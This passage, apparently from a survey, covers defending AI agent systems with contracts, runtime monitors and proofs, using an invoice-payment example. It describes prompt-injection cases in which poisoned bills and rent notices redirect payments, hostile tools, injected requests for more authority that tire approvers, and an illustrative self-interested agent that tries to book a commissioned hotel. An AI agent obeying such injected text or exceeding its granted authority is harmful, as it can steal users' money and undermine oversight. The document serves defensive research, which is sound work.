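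The trusted context also needs to be defined carefully. If an agent saves an invoice under a file name the sender chose, and the policy model treats file names as trusted, the sender can influence the policy.

### TraceGrant: from a request to a contract

TraceGrant, the system by Liao and colleagues, produces the more detailed kind of rule that the payment card example requires. Before the agent opens the invoice or anything else from outside, a language model reads Ana's request and a frozen list of tool descriptions. It drafts a contract in four parts, which for Ana could be:

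| Part | What it specifies | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| MAY | Permitted effects, their limits and how often they may happen | One payment from account 17, at most $500 |
| MUST | Required steps and their order | Read the invoice, find the supplier in the register, then pay |
| BIND | Where each authority-bearing argument may come from | The amount from the invoice, the payee from the register |
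| VERIFY | What counts as completion | The bank reports a payment with this payee and amount |

Ordinary code then checks that the draft's tools and argument types exist, that its required steps have no circular dependencies, and that each authority-bearing argument has a permitted source. It also checks that the limits are consistent and that the system can observe whether each effect succeeded. A draft that fails any check never takes effect. But a draft could pass every check and still be one Ana would disagree with, such as one that takes the payee from the invoice instead of the register.

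The contract stays fixed while the agent works, and the runtime fills in its blanks. When the agent reads the invoice, the runtime records the amount as evidence only if it came from the tool, query and field that BIND specifies. When the agent proposes the payment, each authority-bearing argument needs a proof that traces it to Ana's request or to recorded evidence. If a search returns several invoices, a fixed rule must select one, because the model's own choice doesn't count as proof.

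The runtime can then allow the call, refuse it, or tell the agent which proof is missing so the agent can look for it. Permission covers one exact call. Afterwards, the runtime compares the bank's result with the call it permitted. It accepts the agent's claim to have finished only after confirming every required step.

On AgentDojo, none of the 949 attacks succeeded, compared with 9.6% without a defence. The agent completed fewer of its tasks when nobody was attacking (80.7%, down from 85.3%) but more under attack (77.3%, up from 73.1%). The average run took 30.2 seconds, up from 22.9.

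With TraceGrant, none of the 400 attacks in Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, succeeded either, compared with 85% without a defence. This is largely because the benchmark attacks an agent by adding hostile tools, and TraceGrant freezes its list of tools before the hostile ones arrive.

On AgentDojo, attack success stayed at zero when the researchers removed the contract and kept the other parts, so the result doesn't show that the contract stopped the attacks. Without the contract, however, 64% of runs broke the task's requirements. Enforcement did matter, since 3.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers gave the agent a plan in ordinary language and enforced nothing.

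Liao and colleagues also compared the generated contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with reference contracts that one annotator wrote by hand and a second verified. Of the 97, 86 matched in substance, six differed only in form, five were too strict and none was too permissive.

### Two poisoned documents

The researchers then selected 100 high-risk cases and designed attacks with full knowledge of the system, including each compiled contract. Two of the attacks succeeded, both on payments much like Ana's.

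In the first, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, where the attacker had replaced the account number and the amount. The contract took the payee from the bill. The runtime confirmed that the account number came from the right file and allowed the payment.

In the second case, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord. The attacker had added a new account number to the notice. The contract specified sources for the transaction number and the amount, but not for the payee, which is an optional argument of the tool that changes scheduled payments. The agent redirected the rent to the attacker.

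The rent case casts doubt on the finding that no contract was too permissive. The case uses a task from the same benchmark, so the reference contract probably had the same gap, in which case comparing the two contracts couldn't reveal it. Liao and colleagues propose requiring a source for every optional argument that carries authority, which would close that gap.

That change wouldn't help with the bill, because the contract matched what the user literally asked for. The system needed to apply a rule from outside the request, such as the register check, or ask the user a question.

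### When the task changes midway

A fixed contract with blanks works only if Ana's request determines the steps, so it fails for data-dependent tasks such as working through her to-do list, where the steps depend on what the list contains.

Sapien handles this by leaving a gap in the policy. Its policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls. A simplified one for Ana's invoice could be:

```
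read_invoice@bill . find_supplier@entry .
pay(payee=PREDICATE(in_register), amount=PREDICATE(matches_bill))
```

The dots mean "then", and `@bill` stores a result under a name. Each `PREDICATE` is a short test that can use the stored results, so the agent may pay only the account it found in the register and only the amount on the bill. For the to-do list, the policy would first permit reading the list and then contain a placeholder, which Sapien expands into new rules after the agent fetches the list. This avoids giving the agent blanket permission at the start, but anyone who can edit the list may be able to influence the new rules.

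Tiffany and colleagues test the policies more severely than an ordinary attack benchmark. They assume the agent is fully hijacked and check whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. The other 15% to 38% of Toolathlon attacks would have been allowed by a policy that a model wrote from an honest request. They also warn that a vague request produces a broad policy.

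Progent revises the whole policy as the agent learns more. A model drafts rules that permit or forbid tool calls with particular arguments, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule permits. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy, so text injected into the result could influence the draft. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile results could loosen Progent's restrictions in this way.

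Shi and colleagues address this danger with a solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions implies another. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy permits and A(P′) the set that the new draft permits. The update takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. Lowering Ana's limit from $500 to $400 would take effect at once. Replacing one supplier with another would need approval, even though the number of permitted payees stays the same, because the new policy permits a payment that the old one didn't.

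The solver establishes that a change adds authority, but not whether Ana wants it. In the paper's example, an email from Alice contains tasks that require new tools, and a later email contains an injected request to forward the inbox. Both can lead to a request for more authority, and an approver has to tell them apart. Automatic narrowing can't give an attacker more authority, but it can block calls that the task requires, as it did in the MasDrift tests.

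On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers had set it to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so this result mainly shows that the model usually drafted sensible policies, not that the solver provided protection. Without any updates, the first draft reduced attack success to 2.5%. In a team of one coordinator and six specialists under a single shared policy, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it.

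Shi and colleagues report that Progent causes little or no loss of completed tasks. When Liao and colleagues ran Progent with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, task completion fell from 85.3% to 73.6% and attack success was 1.5%. They were comparing Progent with their own system, though they used its published code and settings.

### What an approver can catch

When a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every expansion, and removed unsuitable rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval. These results support human review, but the reviewer was careful, and an office worker who has already approved many harmless updates that day may pay less attention.

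Tsai and Bagdasarian cite research on smartphone permissions and similar systems to argue that repeated confirmations tire people and lead them to grant too much. They expect policies that fit the task to cause less fatigue, but they haven't tested this because their prototype didn't ask users to confirm anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts human error as a factor in two of the eleven real attacks it covers, but two cases can't show how often people approve something harmful.

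Teams of agents could make this worse. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. An attacker might exploit this by injecting requests for more authority. Each request could produce another prompt, and Ana might approve the harmful one just to clear the queue.

The content of the prompt also matters. In a separate approval step, TraceGrant displays the exact tool and arguments through a trusted channel and asks the user to authenticate again. The approval covers one call, and any change to the arguments requires a new decision. Showing Ana the exact call is better than asking her to approve a policy written as search patterns. But the step applies only when untrusted text in a message or note looks dangerous, for example because it contains commands. The poisoned bill and the altered rent notice didn't trigger it, and both led to ordinary payments.

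Even a well-designed prompt can't supply facts that Ana doesn't have. If the supplier is new, the register has no account number to show beside the one on the invoice. She would have to confirm the invoice's number with the supplier, using contact details from a source other than the invoice.

### Narrow defaults and flexibility

The case for narrow defaults is that wrongly refusing a payment usually causes a delay, while wrongly permitting one can lose the money. A refusal also needn't end the task. TraceGrant tells the agent what evidence is missing, and Sapien returns refusals to the agent so it can try another permitted route without interrupting the user.

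The argument for flexibility is that repeated refusals can do harm. When nobody was attacking, TraceGrant's agent had a task completion rate 4.6 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. If a company's agents keep failing at ordinary work, someone will probably widen their permissions or turn on automatic approval, which may leave the company less protected than a moderately flexible policy would have. Delays can also be harmful, as with the apartment deposit that Bhatia and Neuman describe.

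The two arguments apply to different parts of the contract. Ana loses little if the agent can choose which invoices to open and in what order, as long as it can't send their contents anywhere. The contract should strictly limit the payee, the amount and the number of payments, because a mistake in any of these may be irreversible. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent should stop and report that the invoice doesn't match the register. Someone other than the agent can then verify the new account and update the register, and the agent can pay the invoice under the original contract.

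## Checking a system against its contract

Ana's company now has a contract and a running system, and it needs to check whether the system meets the contract. An engineer can put a monitor in front of the tools, prove a theorem about the system, or test it. The choice depends on the clause, because some of Ana's terms cannot be enforced by any monitor.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can check only one run at a time, up to the action an agent is about to take. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each occur at a definite point in a run and cannot be undone. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) state this requirement in terms of evidence, saying that the run up to that point must be enough to show the violation.

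"At most one payment" is a safety property, because a second payment permanently violates it. "The supplier eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. An unfinished run can't prove a violation, because the money might still arrive. A monitor that blocked every payment would satisfy all the safety properties in Ana's contract but be useless to her.

The monitor can't check noninterference either, because that requires comparing runs and the monitor sees only one. If the supplier receives the word "Thanks" in the reference field, the monitor can't determine from that run whether a different balance would have produced a different word. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as keeping anything with the statement's label out of messages to the supplier. This rule also blocks harmless messages, such as one from an agent that reads the balance but writes "Thanks" whatever the balance is.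 That message leaks nothing, but the monitor blocks it because of its label.

Ana's principals and authority clauses are safety properties. The monitor can immediately recognise a payment with a forged signature, a second payment or a payment after midnight as a violation, provided it keeps a record of earlier payments. The rule that the payee's account must match the register is also a safety property, although it belongs to the information-flow clause. The secrecy of the statement and the rule that the invoice may influence the amount and little else are noninterference properties, so the monitor enforces the stricter stand-in for each.

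The TCB clause doesn't describe runs at all, but lists the components that the monitor depends on.

In the recovery clause, refusing calls after Ana cancels the grant is a safety property, but "The payment service asks the bank to recall the money" is a liveness property because the clause gives no deadline. Adding "within one hour" would make it a safety property, since an hour without a request would prove a violation. The monitor still couldn't enforce it by refusing actions, because refusing one action never makes another happen, and some component has to send the request. David and colleagues note that monitors that can edit a run, instead of only suppressing parts of it, can enforce some policies beyond safety, though they don't use that power in their own design.

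### Alignment Contracts

The Alignment Contracts framework shows in full what checking safety properties involves. It starts from an effect alphabet, a finite list of the kinds of effect that the contract covers. The version for testing websites has three kinds: network requests, file access and program execution. Each kind has its own parameters. A network request, for example, has a destination, port and protocol, and may have a method and size. Other systems can use other alphabets, and Ana's could consist of payments and messages.

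The monitor admits a proposed effect only if it passes five tests:

- Its target is in scope.
- An allow rule covers it.
- No forbid rule covers it, since forbid rules take precedence.
- It fits every budget.
- Every disclosure it declares goes to a permitted destination.

The budget test adds the cost of the new effect to the cost of everything already admitted:

cost of this effect + total cost of earlier effects ≤ budget

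Suppose Ana's budgets are one payment and $500, and the scope for payments is her supplier register. Her agents propose five effects in a row.

| Proposed effect | Total before | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $480 to the thief's account | Nothing | Refused, because the account is out of scope |
| Pay $480 to the supplier | Nothing | Allowed |
| Pay the supplier another $15 | 1 payment, $480 | Refused, because $495 fits the budget but two payments don't |
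| Send the supplier a message declared to contain the statement | 1 payment, $480 | Refused, because the disclosure is forbidden |
| Send the supplier a "payment confirmation" with the balance in its text | 1 payment, $480 | Allowed |

The last row is a leak. The contract controls declared disclosures and doesn't inspect message text, so the software that describes a message to the monitor has to declare what the message contains.

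A program can always decide whether a given effect is admissible, as long as it can evaluate the individual rules. If the monitor keeps running totals, the work per effect depends on the number of budgets and declared disclosures, not on the length of the history. However, no program can determine in advance, for every tool, whether the tool will attempt a forbidden effect. A tool could run an arbitrary computation and attempt a forbidden effect only if that computation finishes, so certifying every tool would require solving the halting problem. This is a good reason to judge effects as they arrive.

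David and colleagues checked the core of the theory with the proof assistant Lean. The central theorem states that the history of admitted effects satisfies the contract at every step, whatever the agents propose. The proof is short. The history starts empty, which breaks no rule. A refused effect leaves it unchanged, and an admitted one has passed all five tests. They also used Lean to confirm that a system that satisfies a stricter contract satisfies a looser one, and that a system that satisfies a combination of two contracts satisfies each of them, if both use the same measures of costs and disclosures.

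Two of the other Lean results prove less than their names suggest, as the paper makes clear. The undecidability theorem assumes the link to a problem already known to be undecidable. The enforcement boundary theorem states that a monitor can enforce a behaviour exactly when the behaviour has certain properties. It assumes both directions of that equivalence, so Lean has not checked a new version of Schneider's result.

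Applying this to a real system depends on the Effect Observability Assumption, which gives whoever deploys the monitor three duties. Every real effect of a listed kind must become a correct event. The event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must stop the effect. The event must also declare every disclosure that the contract is meant to control. Lean can't check whether these duties are met, and all three depend on where the monitor is placed. A check in the operating system's kernel can detect where an encrypted web request is going, but not whether the request reads a page or submits a form. A contract that permits only reading therefore needs a monitor that inspects the request before encryption.

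Multi-agent systems also change while they run, for example when an agent creates a helper. The theorem still holds after such changes only if each of them keeps every effect under the monitor, which the proof again assumes. Ana's contract would need one addition to the mechanised core, a rule about time, to express her midnight deadline. David and colleagues present a formal model and report no measurements of a working system.

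### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Someone who writes allow and forbid rules has to work out which actions could cause problems. Ciliberto and colleagues leave that work to the agent. The parties to a contract state what must remain true, and before each tool call the agent has to prove that the call will keep it true.

The agent sends its call and a proof, written in Lean, to a program called the Airlock. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the call. Otherwise it rejects the call and returns an error message, and the agent can try again. The agent may get the proof from its own model, another model or an automated prover, because the guarantee depends only on the check. Finding a proof can be hard even when checking it is easy, and this design leaves the finding to the agent, which doesn't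 have to be trusted.

Let v be what the agent can see of the system's state, and let C be the conditions that the parties agreed on. Leaving delays aside, the agent must prove that for every active state s that looks like v and satisfies C:

- the tool's model covers this call in state s, and
- every state that the model says could arise during the call also satisfies C.

Suppose Ana requires the total charge to stay within $500, and the payment tool's model includes a possible bank fee of up to $15. The agent can prove that a payment of $480 is safe, because 480 + 15 = 495, but it can't prove that $490 is safe, because 490 + 15 = 505, even if the bank usually charges less. Someone writing an ordinary permission rule would have to remember the fee and lower the limit to $485. Here the proof takes the fee from the tool's model. If the model omitted the fee, the agent could prove that $490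 was safe and the bank could still charge Ana $505.

The proof must also account for what the agent can't see. If a helper might already have spent part of the $500 and the payment agent can't see the running total, the payment agent has to prove that its payment is safe no matter how much the helper spent. It probably can't, so the contract's author should let it see the total.

The system may change while an agent prepares a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which can wait, correct something or end the contract. The agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must hold after any changes that could occur during those steps.

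A worked example in the paper covers safety and completion. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed model has rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, but it can't prove that this is allowed. The session is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that the Airlock doesn't need to detect the self-interest or the prompt injection.

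The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee. To collect it, the agency's agent must call a settlement tool, which requires a proof that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted. The payment then starts without the family's approval, so the family can't withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control routine ends the contract and refunds the family.

This approach handles completion by turning parts of it into safety properties. "The trip gets arranged" is a liveness property that nobody can enforce, but "the agency receives nothing before the trip is arranged" and "the contract doesn't stay open past its deadline" are safety properties. The theorem about deadlines guarantees only that settlement or termination starts in time, so the bank might still take a week to make the transfer or fail to make it.

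The main theorem rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well. The checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as specified, and the agent must have no other way to act on the system. The control routine must start the contract in a compliant state and keep it compliant. The tools' models must include everything that could happen during a call, the recorded state must describe the world correctly, and the agreed conditions must be enough to protect what the parties care about. For Ana, the assumptions about tools and records are likely to be the hardest to meet, since a proof about a ledger doesn't prevent the bank from charging something that the ledger omits. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest building contracts from reusable modules and naming who is responsible for each remaining assumption.

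The paper mechanises its theory in Lean but does not yet establish whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough for ordinary work. It leaves the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper, so the theory doesn't yet cover Ana's system, in which three agents share one account.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Both of these approaches give a yes or no for each action. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, instead asks how often an agent keeps its rules over a whole session. His definition of satisfaction has three parameters, written (p, δ, k), and an agent meets it over a session of a given length if two things are true:

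- With probability at least p, every hard rule holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft rules, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent must keep every hard rule throughout at least 95% of sessions. In at least 95% of sessions, whenever two or more soft rules fail together, at least nine must hold again within three steps. Applied to Ana's hard rules, this standard would allow a payment to a thief in up to one session out of twenty.

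Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. It gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that every violation is repaired is at least 95%. But this second figure measures the chance of repairing violations, not of avoiding them, so only the first is useful for a violation that can't be undone, such as leaking a bank statement.

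His drift bound concerns gradual change over a long session. A drift score D combines the weighted share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix. Bhardwaj models its change over time as

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts when nothing corrects it, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. The correction grows with D, so the score settles around the value at which the two forces balance:

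average drift = α / γ

With a drift rate of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.25, D averages 0.2. Doubling the recovery rate halves this average. Noise makes D fluctuate around the average, and another formula gives an upper limit on how often D rises far above it.

The mathematics is standard, but the equation is an assumption about how agents behave, and a real agent might change suddenly after reading one hostile page. The paper emphasises the condition γ > α, which keeps the average below 1. But the score can never exceed 1 by definition, so that condition alone guarantees nothing, and a designer has to aim for a much smaller ratio of α to γ. An average can also hide a single serious violation, because a drift of 0.2 could come from a series of informal greetings or from sending out Ana's statement.

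The composition result asks when two agents in a chain keep a combined contract. There are four conditions:

- The first agent's output has the form that the second expects.
- That output, together with a rule for the handoff, satisfies the second agent's preconditions.
- The first agent's rules permit no action that the second agent's rules forbid.
- If the first agent has to recover from a violation, it still leaves the second a usable starting point.

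The third condition is a problem for security. If Ana lets the reader agent open outside documents but forbids the payment agent to do so, her system violates the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. Dividing authority in this way is one of the main reasons to use separate agents.

For probabilities, Bhardwaj multiplies. Five agents that each comply with probability 0.95, joined by four handoffs that each work with probability 0.98, give

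0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71

The product assumes that the second agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first, as long as the handoff was good. When every agent in a chain has to comply, agents that fail on the same runs leave more runs in which none fails, so Bhardwaj's warning that the result may be too optimistic when agents share a model isn't quite right. Shared weaknesses cause harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Adding the failure rates gives a bound that doesn't require independence: 5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.33, so the chain works at least 67% of the time.

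Bhardwaj reports that agents complied with hard rules 88% to 100% of the time across 1,980 sessions with seven models, and that checking an action took less than 10 milliseconds. Agents with contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, though agents without contracts had no rules to check their behaviour against. Bhardwaj works for the consultancy Accenture and has a patent pending on the system.

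### Ordinary runs and adversaries

Verification can also compute probabilities instead of only measuring them. Bhardwaj points out that his definition translates into a logic that existing programs called model checkers can handle, provided someone can approximate the agent with a finite model of its states and choices. He describes Pro2Guard, a system that learns such a model from recorded runs and uses it to anticipate violations.

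The result is sound only if it is a limit that the real system can't exceed under the stated assumptions. Using observed frequencies as if they were the true rates doesn't guarantee such a limit. If testers see no failure in 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 runs with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 0.05. A sound calculation has to include this uncertainty at every step. It also needs a justification for the claim that the finite model leaves out nothing important.

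It also has to treat an attacker's decisions as decisions and not as chance events. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains an injected instruction, the reader agent passes it on 20% of the time, and the payment agent then requests the payment 50% of the time. Over ordinary invoices, the chance of a bad request is

0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Someone who wants to rob Ana will certainly send a hostile invoice, so the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 10%. They can also choose the wording. The 20% and the 50% came from wordings that the testers happened to try, and a better one could exceed both, so the only safe bound on a bad request is 100%. A monitor that refuses the payment every time keeps the bound on a bad payment at zero.

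Ana's company can still use a probability measured over ordinary runs to estimate how often an agent will misread an amount, how many requests a person will have to review, and how much work the agents will finish. The probability applies to an attacker only if the attacker behaves like the runs in the test set.

### Tests that could fail

Even a proved design needs testing, because the proof covers only a model of the software. In fault injection, testers cause a failure on purpose and watch what happens. The most useful fault for testing a security contract is a hijacked agent, which testers can simulate by inserting a forbidden call directly, as in the tests of Continuity and of Muruaga's monitor.

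Ordinary failures need testing too. For Ana's system, testers could take the supplier register offline, set one machine's clock an hour slow, drop the bank's reply, or start two payment agents at the same moment. They should write down the expected result before each test. For example, if the register is offline, the monitor should refuse the payment rather than skip the check.

To test secrecy, testers compare runs that differ only in the balance of account 17. A model's wording varies between runs anyway, so they need many runs with each balance to compare how often each message appears. This can reveal a leak that label rules miss, such as a change of tone, but it can't rule out others, since another balance or wording might produce one.

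Testers can check whether a clause stops any attacks by removing it alone and repeating the same attacks. If payments to the thief now go through with the register check switched off, the check was stopping them. If nothing changes, as happened on AgentDojo when Liao and colleagues removed TraceGrant's contract, either another clause stops the same attacks or none of the test attacks required this clause to stop it. Two clauses that stop the same attacks will both look unnecessary when removed one at a time, so testers should also remove them together before anyone deletes either.

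Testers also need to count proposals and effects separately. Suppose one model proposes the thief's payment in 80 of 200 attacked runs and the monitor refuses all 80, while another model never proposes it. Both systems have zero bad effects, but only the first set of runs tests the monitor. Testers should count effects from the bank statement, because a payment that bypassed the monitor wouldn't appear in the monitor's log. Ciliberto and colleagues add that an evaluation must report completed tasks as well as violations and rejected calls, so that a defence can't score well by rejecting everything.

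A multi-agent system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to having several agents. Yang and colleagues, whose survey includes an audit of 44 evaluation works, check for this by removing the relation between the agents and seeing whether the failure remains. In Ana's system, testers could give the invoice directly to the payment agent instead of presenting it as a colleague's report, while keeping the model, tools and text the same. If the agent requests the thief's payment just as often, the problem is how a single agent handles hostile text, and reorganizing the agents won't fix it. If the requests stop, the relation contributed to the failure, perhaps because the agent trusts a colleague's report more than an invoice.

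The relation can be a message, a shared memory or a delegated grant, so testers should remove these one at a time and hold the rest constant. Holding the rest constant is difficult. In the MasDrift experiments, for example, making a hierarchy deeper also changed other things.

For each clause of Ana's contract, the table lists a way to check it and the strongest evidence found for that kind of check. The recovery clause has two rows because its parts are different kinds of property.

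| Clause | Property | Method | Assumption | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Safety: every payment request traces back to a listed principal | The tool verifies signatures on each call | Each key belongs to the named principal and nobody has stolen it | Test with live models: the gate built by Zhu and colleagues refused every invalid proof |
| Authority | Safety: one payment of at most $500, before midnight | A monitor with a shared running total | Every payment passes the monitor | Machine-checked proof by David and colleagues, which covers budgets but not deadlines |
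| Information flow | Noninterference, which compares runs | Label rules that forbid more than necessary, plus paired runs | Labels are correct at the source, and a model's replies depend only on the conversation | Machine-checked proof by Garby and colleagues, for programs in their own language |
| TCB | A claim about components, not runs | Attestation, code review and proofs about single components | The hardware's own attestation works | Machine-checked proof by Bodea and colleagues of an attestation protocol, but not of its code |
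| Recovery: stopping and retrying | Safety: no payment after cancellation and no duplicates | A durable ledger and restart tests | The ledger survives, and the bank recognises repeated keys | Conformance test: CapLease produced no duplicate payment in 12,000 restarts |
| Recovery: recalling the money | Liveness, or safety once it has a deadline | A component that acts by itself, plus fault injection | The bank cooperates | Small test with live models: the system by Perera and colleagues handled a failed flight booking in two of three runs with one model and none with another |
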